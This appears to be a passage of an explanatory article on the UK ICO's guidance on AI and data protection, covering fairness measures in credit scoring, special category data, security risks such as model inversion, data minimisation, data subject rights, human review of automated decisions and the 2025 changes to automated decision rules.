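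Accuracy also changes over time, because the population changes or people adapt to the system. The ICO asked organisations to watch for this "drift", decide in advance how much of it would require retraining, and check more often where errors could do more harm. If the skills needed for a job change every two years, an employer should consider retraining its CV-scoring model at least that often. The ICO also asked organisations that buy a system to test the vendor's accuracy claims before relying on them.

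### Discrimination and the three fairness measures

In the draft's main example of discrimination, a bank trains a system on data about past borrowers and finds that it tends to give women lower credit scores. The ICO gave two likely causes. The training data may contain far fewer women than men, in which case the model fits the patterns that predict repayment by men and may underrate women even if they repaid more often. Or the data may reflect past prejudice. If loan officers used to turn women down unfairly, a model trained on their decisions is likely to do the same.

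Leaving sex out of the data does not solve the problem, because other details, such as occupation, can act as proxies for it. A bank with too few women in its data could add data on more women. If the data reflected prejudice, the bank could alter the data, the learning process or the finished model. It would need a measurable definition of fairness to check whether these changes had worked. The ICO described three groups of measures, which it had already set out in a June 2019 blog post, republished by Wired-Gov as *Human bias and discrimination in AI systems*.

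- Anti-classification: the model does not use protected characteristics such as sex or race. Some versions also remove proxies, such as attendance at a single-sex school, but removing them all may leave little that is useful for prediction.
- Outcome or error parity: different groups receive favourable decisions, or suffer mistakes, equally often.
- Equal calibration: a given score means the same for every group. If 80% of the men rated low-risk repay their loans, so do 80% of the women.

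The ICO warned that these measures often conflict. A hypothetical example shows why. A bank approves every applicant in its low-risk band and refuses the rest.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 68 |
| In the low-risk band (approved) | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, would repay | 40 (80%) | 64 (80%) |
| In the high-risk band (refused) | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, would repay | 10 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
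| Repayers wrongly refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Defaulters wrongly approved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Calibration is equal, since men and women within each band repay at the same rate. But the bank approves 50% of men and 80% of women, so it fails outcome parity. It also fails error parity, because it is more than three times as likely to refuse a man who would repay as a woman who would.

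The bank cannot avoid this result as long as it keeps these two bands and their repayment rates. If *p* is the share of a group in the low-risk band, the group's overall repayment rate must equal 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). The overall rate is 0.5 for men and 0.68 for women, so *p* is 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women. To approve 80 men, the bank would have to accept 30 from the high-risk band, of whom about 24 would default. Only 46 of the 80 approved men (57.5%) would then repay, compared with 80% of the approved women, so calibration would no longer be equal.

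The ICO says equal calibration is incompatible with both outcome parity and error parity unless the groups' actual outcomes are the same. This is slightly too strong. With more than two bands, a bank can sometimes equalise approvals and stay calibrated, and a model that never made mistakes would satisfy both calibration and error parity. For imperfect models, though, the conflict between calibration and error parity is hard to avoid. The ICO also warned against combining outcome parity with anti-classification, because an algorithm that has to equalise results without using sex may rely on irrelevant proxies.

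The draft mistakenly defined parity as equal "numbers" of outcomes or errors rather than equal rates. If 1,000 men and 100 women applied, the bank could approve at most 100 men under this definition, even if it approved every woman.

The ICO did not say which measure an organisation should prefer. It wanted senior managers to approve the choice, understand its limits and justify it in the same way as other trade-offs. A bank that cares most about giving scores a consistent meaning will probably choose calibration, while one more worried about turning away good customers from one group has reason to prefer error parity. Either bank would have to explain its choice to the group that did worse.

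### Special category data in bias testing

An organisation can only compare groups if it knows who belongs to them. Even anti-classification may require this information, because it is often hard to tell whether a detail is a proxy for race without data on race. The Equality Act 2010 protects people against discrimination on grounds such as age, sex, race, religion and disability, but data protection law treats only some of these as special category data. A bank therefore needs a lawful basis, but not an Article 9 condition, to label applicants by age or sex for a test. For race, religion or sexual orientation it needs both, and it may also need both for disability or pregnancy because they can reveal information about health.

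The ICO gave two examples of such conditions. An employer that collects the religious beliefs of a sample of applicants, to see whether its CV-scoring system disadvantages applicants of some religions, can rely on a condition for monitoring equality of opportunity in the Data Protection Act 2018. A university researcher who labels photographs by race to test commercial facial recognition systems can rely on the condition for research.

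The equality condition covers monitoring but not decisions about particular people. An employer might want its system to consider applicants' disabilities so that it does not mark them down for employment gaps caused by a disability. The employer would then be using health data to make decisions about individuals, and would need their explicit consent or a different public interest condition. The ICO recognised that including disability may sometimes be fairer than ignoring it, so the law can make the fairer design harder to justify. In the current edition, the ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* acknowledges that no Article 9 condition deals specifically with testing AI for discrimination.

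A system may also infer special category data by accident. If an employer trains a recruitment system on staff ratings in which managers systematically underrated disabled employees, the system may learn to recognise signs of disability in applications and mark those applicants down. This inference may be a hidden intermediate step that the employer cannot detect from the inputs and outputs. In the draft, the ICO told organisations to assess and monitor this possibility, and to have an Article 9 condition where necessary.

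Respondents wanted to know when an inference required a condition for processing special category data. The ICO replied that an organisation unsure whether its system makes such inferences may want to identify a condition as a precaution, but has no legal duty to. Intention and the certainty of the inference also matter. In March 2023 the ICO added that an inference is likely to count as special category data if the organisation can or intends to draw it, or intends to treat someone differently because of it. Yet the current text also requires a condition whenever a system actually infers such data, even unintentionally. An employer that cannot see inside its model may not know whether that duty applies, so identifying a condition as a precaution is safer, if one fits.

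### The Equality Act objection

The most serious objection to the draft's treatment of discrimination was that an organisation could follow it and still break equality law. Respondents told the ICO that complying with the fairness principle does not guarantee compliance with the Equality Act, that some disparities are not discrimination in law, and that some discrimination is lawful. Some of the draft's techniques would not reduce the legal risk and could conflict with the Act.

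In the example of the invented bank, men receive fewer approvals than women, but the bank might defend its rule as a proportionate way of lending only to people who are likely to repay. If a court agreed, the disparity would not be unlawful indirect discrimination. If the bank instead sought outcome parity by accepting 30 men from the high-risk band while refusing women with the same scores, it would be treating those women less favourably because of their sex. That is likely to be direct discrimination, which the bank could not normally defend as proportionate.

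The draft had mentioned the Equality Act and warned that using separate models for men and women might be illegal, but it had not applied the same caution to its fairness measures. The ICO conceded the point, said that the guidance covered only the fairness principle, and made clear in July 2020 that the techniques might not be suitable for complying with equality law. In the current edition, it warns more bluntly that the techniques "in some cases may contradict" that law and that organisations should not rely on them to comply with it. The correction was necessary, but it does not specify which adjustments are safe for a bank to make. For that, the ICO refers readers to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator.

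### What changed in March 2023

The ICO revised the guidance on 15 March 2023 after British companies asked it to clarify what fairness required of AI. It split the chapter on lawfulness, fairness and transparency into separate chapters. It also moved statistical accuracy to a chapter on the accuracy principle, though it still considered it key to fairness. According to the ICO, fairness concerns both how an organisation processes data and what happens to people as a result. A system can therefore be unfair without discriminating, for example by using people's data in a way they would not have expected.

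The ICO now gives statistical measures a smaller role. It points out that an employer may use them to check the balance of men and women on a shortlist, but that they do not measure the terms of employment or the suitability of the candidates. It asks organisations to consider the imbalance of power between them and the people they assess, and whether a system's decisions will feed back into its future training data. It also lists more causes of discrimination, including badly labelled data, developers' cultural assumptions and a definition of the "best candidate" that already favours one group. A new annex covers fairness at each stage of a system's life, from defining the problem to retiring the system.

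The three measures have largely disappeared from the main text. The chapter on bias no longer names them or explains calibration, though the ICO still warns that removing protected characteristics is unlikely to be enough and that some measures conflict. The broader approach is closer to what the law means by fairness and makes it harder to present a good score as compliance. But it gives data scientists less help with choosing between measures, which they still have to do.

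The text may soon change again. A notice on the ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) states that the chapter is under review because of the 2025 Act. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's new guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

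## Security, data minimisation, individual rights and human oversight

The third part of the draft covered keeping personal data secure and using no more of it than necessary. The fourth covered people's rights over their data, including the right to challenge an automated decision. This fourth part is more out of date than the rest, because Parliament has since rewritten the law on automated decisions.

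### Security risks

AI makes personal data harder to track because developers copy it so often. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer shares its past hiring decisions with a recruitment firm building a CV filter. The employer copies records into a separate database, exports a selection and sends the compressed files to the recruiter, which uploads them to the cloud, cleans them and saves them again. Each copy could be lost or stolen. The ICO told technical staff to log each movement of the data, delete intermediate files once they were no longer needed and, where the risk justified it, remove identifying details before sharing anything.

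Most developers rely on other people's code. The ICO cited a study of popular machine learning frameworks that found up to 887,000 lines of code and 137 dependencies on outside software. It also pointed to a flaw in NumPy, a widely used programming library, revealed in January 2019, that could let attackers run malicious code disguised as training data. Organisations therefore had to assess outside code as well as their own. The ICO suggested subscribing to security alerts and keeping AI development separate from other computer systems.

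Even if nobody steals the training data, the finished model may reveal some of it. In a model inversion attack, someone who already knows a little about a person in the training data uses the model to learn more. Researchers demonstrated this on a medical model that predicted anticoagulant doses. An attacker who knew some of the patients' demographic details could infer their genetic markers. Other researchers reconstructed faces from a facial recognition system by submitting random images and observing the names and confidence scores it returned. The pictures were imperfect, but human reviewers could match them to the right people with 95% accuracy.

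A membership inference attack reveals only whether someone was in a model's training data. The attacker can look for unusually confident predictions, which models tend to give about people in their training data. If a model was trained on hospital records, being in the data means that the person visited one of the hospitals. If all the patients in those records had HIV, the attack also reveals the person's diagnosis.

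Some models contain personal data by design. A support vector machine keeps a few key examples from its training data and uses them to sort new cases into categories. A company that sells such a model may be handing over some of its customers' records, and the ICO told sellers to treat this as a transfer of personal data.

Developers can reduce the risk of attack by avoiding overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples instead of learning general patterns. They can also withhold confidence scores, or keep the model on their own servers and watch for suspicious queries. A developer that gives clients the whole model cannot easily monitor how they use it, but the draft still made the developer responsible for "ensuring" that the clients' use did not expose the training data.

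Read literally, the draft treated any data leak of this kind as a failure by the developer. Respondents called this unreasonable because a developer cannot always guarantee that no data will leak. The ICO agreed, and in July 2020 it made developers responsible for "assessing and mitigating" the risk. The new wording is fairer, since no developer can rule out an attack that nobody has invented yet. But it gives less protection to the people in the data, because a developer that took sensible precautions may have done all that the ICO expects even if data leaks.

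### Using less data

Under data minimisation, an organisation may use a large dataset, but it must be able to show that it needs the personal data it uses. The simplest way to minimise data is feature selection, which means keeping only the details that are useful for the model's task. If a bank's credit model predicts repayment equally well without customers' locations, the bank should leave locations out. The ICO added that an organisation cannot justify having collected data by showing that it later proved useful.

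One respondent suggested that the need to avoid overfitting might justify holding more data. The ICO added to the guidance that overfitting can result from too many features or too few examples. Removing features can therefore help both privacy and accuracy, but correcting for too few examples usually requires data about more people.

Developers can also add noise, meaning random changes that obscure individuals but preserve general patterns. Suppose an app asks 1,000 users whether they have ever missed a loan payment. Each phone sends the true answer half the time and a random yes or no the other half, and 40% of the answers are yes. Random answers account for 25 percentage points of that, and true answers for the other 15. Since only half the answers are true, about 30% of users have missed a payment. A yes from any one user proves little, because a quarter of those who never missed a payment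 would also send one.

Differential privacy quantifies this protection by limiting how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. In this example, a yes is three times as likely from a user who missed a payment (75%) as from one who did not (25%). The formal definition caps this ratio at *e*^ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Here ε is about 1.1. If the phones sent the true answer only a tenth of the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, but the typical error in the developer's estimate would rise from about 3 percentage points to about 16.

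Respondents said methods such as differential privacy were not mature enough for real use. The ICO accepted this and warned in July 2020 that differential privacy might be unsuitable or too immature for a particular organisation. It also added a passage on synthetic data (artificial data that imitates real records) at respondents' suggestion.

Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In a research project, for example, each hospital trains a model on its own patients and shares only the patterns it finds. Those patterns can still reveal something about individual patients. The ICO also warned that the hospitals might be joint controllers even though none of them sees the others' records.

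Local inference means running the trained model on the user's device. For example, a news app can send every user the same stories and use a model on the phone to choose which to show, so the user's reading habits never leave the phone. In the ICO's view, the company that creates and distributes the model is still a controller.

A phone can also convert a photograph into a faceprint, a set of measurements of the face, and send that to a facial recognition system instead of the picture. The ICO rightly rejected some respondents' argument that faceprints are not personal data because only one specific model can use them to identify anyone. Identifying people with that model is the purpose of a faceprint. A faceprint used in this way is also special category data.

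### Rights over training data, outputs and models

People have the right to see their personal data, have it corrected or erased and, in some cases, take it to another provider. The table shows how the draft applied these rights to AI.

| Right | Training data | Outputs about a person | Data inside a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Applies if the organisation can identify the person | Applies | Applies, but the organisation may be unable to find data that the model reveals by accident |
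| Rectification | Applies, even if the error barely affects the model | Applies to incorrect facts, but not to predictions presented as predictions | May require retraining |
| Erasure | Usually applies | Applies | May require retraining or deleting the model |
| Portability | Applies to data the person provided under consent or a contract | Does not apply | Not discussed |

Training data often contains no names, but it may still be personal data. For example, a shop might train a model on purchase histories, one of which has a pattern unique to one customer. If she makes a request about her data and includes a list of her recent purchases, the shop may be able to find her record, and must then respond. The shop does not have to collect extra information just to make records identifiable, so it can refuse the request if neither it nor the customer can identify hers.

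The right to rectification applies even when an error matters little to the organisation. A wrong address in a shop's delivery system may send a parcel to the wrong house, while the same mistake in the data it uses to train a model would hardly affect the model. The shop may think the delivery record is more urgent, but it cannot ignore a request to correct the training data.

An organisation will rarely have grounds to refuse a request to erase personal data from its training data, because removing one person from a large dataset is unlikely to stop it from training its model. It can usually keep a model it has already trained, unless the model contains the person's data or someone could infer the data from it.

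The right to data portability covers data that people provide, including what they type into a form and records of how they use a service. If an organisation substantially transforms this data for training, the new version may no longer count as data the person provided, but the original still does. The right does not cover predictions, because the organisation produces them.

Models that contain training data by design raise the hardest practical problem. A support vector machine keeps a small share of its training examples, and the software may have a function to retrieve them, so the organisation can often give people access to their data. Erasing an example may mean retraining the model without it. The draft said that this "should not be prohibitively costly" if the organisation manages its models well. Respondents disagreed, and the ICO conceded that the cost could sometimes be prohibitive,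 but it did not explain how an organisation that cannot afford to retrain should handle the request.

If a model might reveal data by accident, the organisation may not know whether a request has any basis unless the person presents evidence, and few people could carry out a model inversion attack to extract their own data as proof. The ICO partly addressed this by telling organisations to test their own models regularly for such leaks.

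Respondents also complained that an organisation may be unable to meet requests if its supplier does not provide the necessary information or functions. The ICO replied that a controller must choose a service that lets people exercise their rights, and that its contract must require the processor to help. An organisation that decides to train AI on data it collected for another purpose must tell the people concerned and check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

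The problem of erasure has grown with generative AI. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists individual rights among the topics covered by the expectations the regulator set for developers on 8 October 2026. According to Heaton, the regulator accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model remains an open problem.

### When human oversight is meaningful

The final pages of the draft explained when a decision counts as solely automated. A bank might let a system reject loan applications by itself, or it might give the system's score to a loan officer who makes the decision. Article 22 restricted only solely automated decisions, which gave banks a reason to add a loan officer. The ICO warned that a decision still counts as solely automated if the officer merely rubber-stamps the system's output. For the involvement to count, the officer must weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant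 factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it.

Even if a bank intends its officers to do this, two problems can leave the system making decisions it was only meant to support. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output and stop using one's own judgement. The other is lack of interpretability. An officer who cannot tell why the system gave a score, or when it might be wrong, may start to accept every recommendation.

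The ICO wanted organisations to address these risks when designing the system because training alone would not be enough. It suggested giving reviewers information that the system does not use. For example, a recruitment system might count an applicant's years of experience while a reviewer judges how well the applicant writes. If the reviewer sees only the same data as the system, the decision may still count as solely automated.

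Explanation tools can help reviewers. LIME, for example, builds a simpler model that approximates how a system behaves in cases similar to the one under review. The ICO cautioned that such tools do not represent the system's actual logic and can mislead. Confidence scores may show reviewers which cases need more attention, but attackers have also used them to reconstruct faces, so an organisation may want to show the scores to its own reviewers and withhold them from outside users.

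The draft also listed ways to test reviewers. An organisation could work out how long a proper review takes, check a sample of decisions, look for reviewers whose results differ from their colleagues', and find out whether staff feel confident overruling the system. It could also run a "mystery shopping" exercise, feeding in deliberately misleading data that should lead the reviewer to disagree with the system.

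These planted cases are useful because a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. If a system is right 95% of the time, careful and careless reviewers will both accept most of its recommendations. A reviewer who accepts nine out of ten planted errors is probably not checking. The ICO did not set a pass mark, but it warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show they assessed its output.

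Many employers still fall short of this standard. In March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment Rewired*, a report on automated hiring. According to Arnold & Porter's summary in *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), many employers using automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions without adequately telling candidates, and several did not realise or acknowledge this. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* also notes significant gaps in compliance.

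People subject to a solely automated decision could ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Respondents asked whether the right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision also covered decisions that a person had helped to make. The ICO clarified that it applies only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When a loan officer signs off a refusal, the borrower therefore has this right only if the officer did not properly consider it, and the borrower has little way of knowing whether the officer did.

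### The new rules on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive. The table compares the old text, from Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, with the new text, from *Rights of the data subject*. Both versions apply to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

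| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People have a right not to be subject to such decisions | Organisations may make them if they provide safeguards |
| Grounds | A contract, legal authority or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except recognised legitimate interest |
| Special category data | Also requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Requires explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
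| Meaning of "solely automated" | Not defined | No meaningful human involvement |
| Main safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, the ICO describes the change to the rules on automated decisions as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Under the earlier rules, an employer that automatically rejected job applicants would often have struggled to show that this was necessary for a contract. It may now be able to rely on its legitimate interests, provided it passes the balancing test, tells applicants about the decision and lets them challenge it.

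The stricter conditions still apply if a decision relies even partly on special category data, which may include data the system has inferred by accident.

The Act puts into law the idea of meaningful human involvement, which the ICO had previously explained only in guidance. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so they could override the ICO's view. Organisations now have less reason to add a token reviewer, because they can make many more decisions without a human reviewer. They can still avoid the safeguards if the human involvement is meaningful.

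### The latest guidance and the statutory code

On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. It explains when the rules apply, when organisations face extra restrictions and what safeguards they must provide. Arnold & Porter report that the ICO expects active review before a decision takes effect. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft also calls for information about the particular decision, so repeating a general privacy notice is not enough.

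The consultation closed on 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter expected the final version that summer, but the ICO's list of planned guidance, *Technology*, gave winter 2026. The ICO had not issued the final version by mid-November. It is keeping the old version available until it finishes the new one, although the law the old version explains has changed.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making that covers children's data. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), the minister described the code as non-binding in a letter. The code will still carry more weight than the 2020 draft or its successors, because courts must take it into account where relevant and the regulator must consider it in enforcement decisions. Arnold & Porter expect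 it to take effect in 2027.

The regulator is also gathering evidence for the code on AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists security, record-keeping and the identity of the controller among the themes. Agents make the 2020 advice on oversight harder to apply, because an agent may take many steps before anyone reviews its work.

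A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026. A board now shares the powers that a single commissioner used to hold, but the regulator's role and powers are the same, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body publishes as the Information Commission's Office, so the initials have not changed.

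The March 2023 edition is still the latest full revision of the *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, but the 2025 Act has made its account of Article 22 out of date. In July 2026, the ICO's list of guidance in development included automated decisions and foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), but not a new edition of the AI guidance. The statutory code will cover many of the same topics and may eventually replace the guidance.
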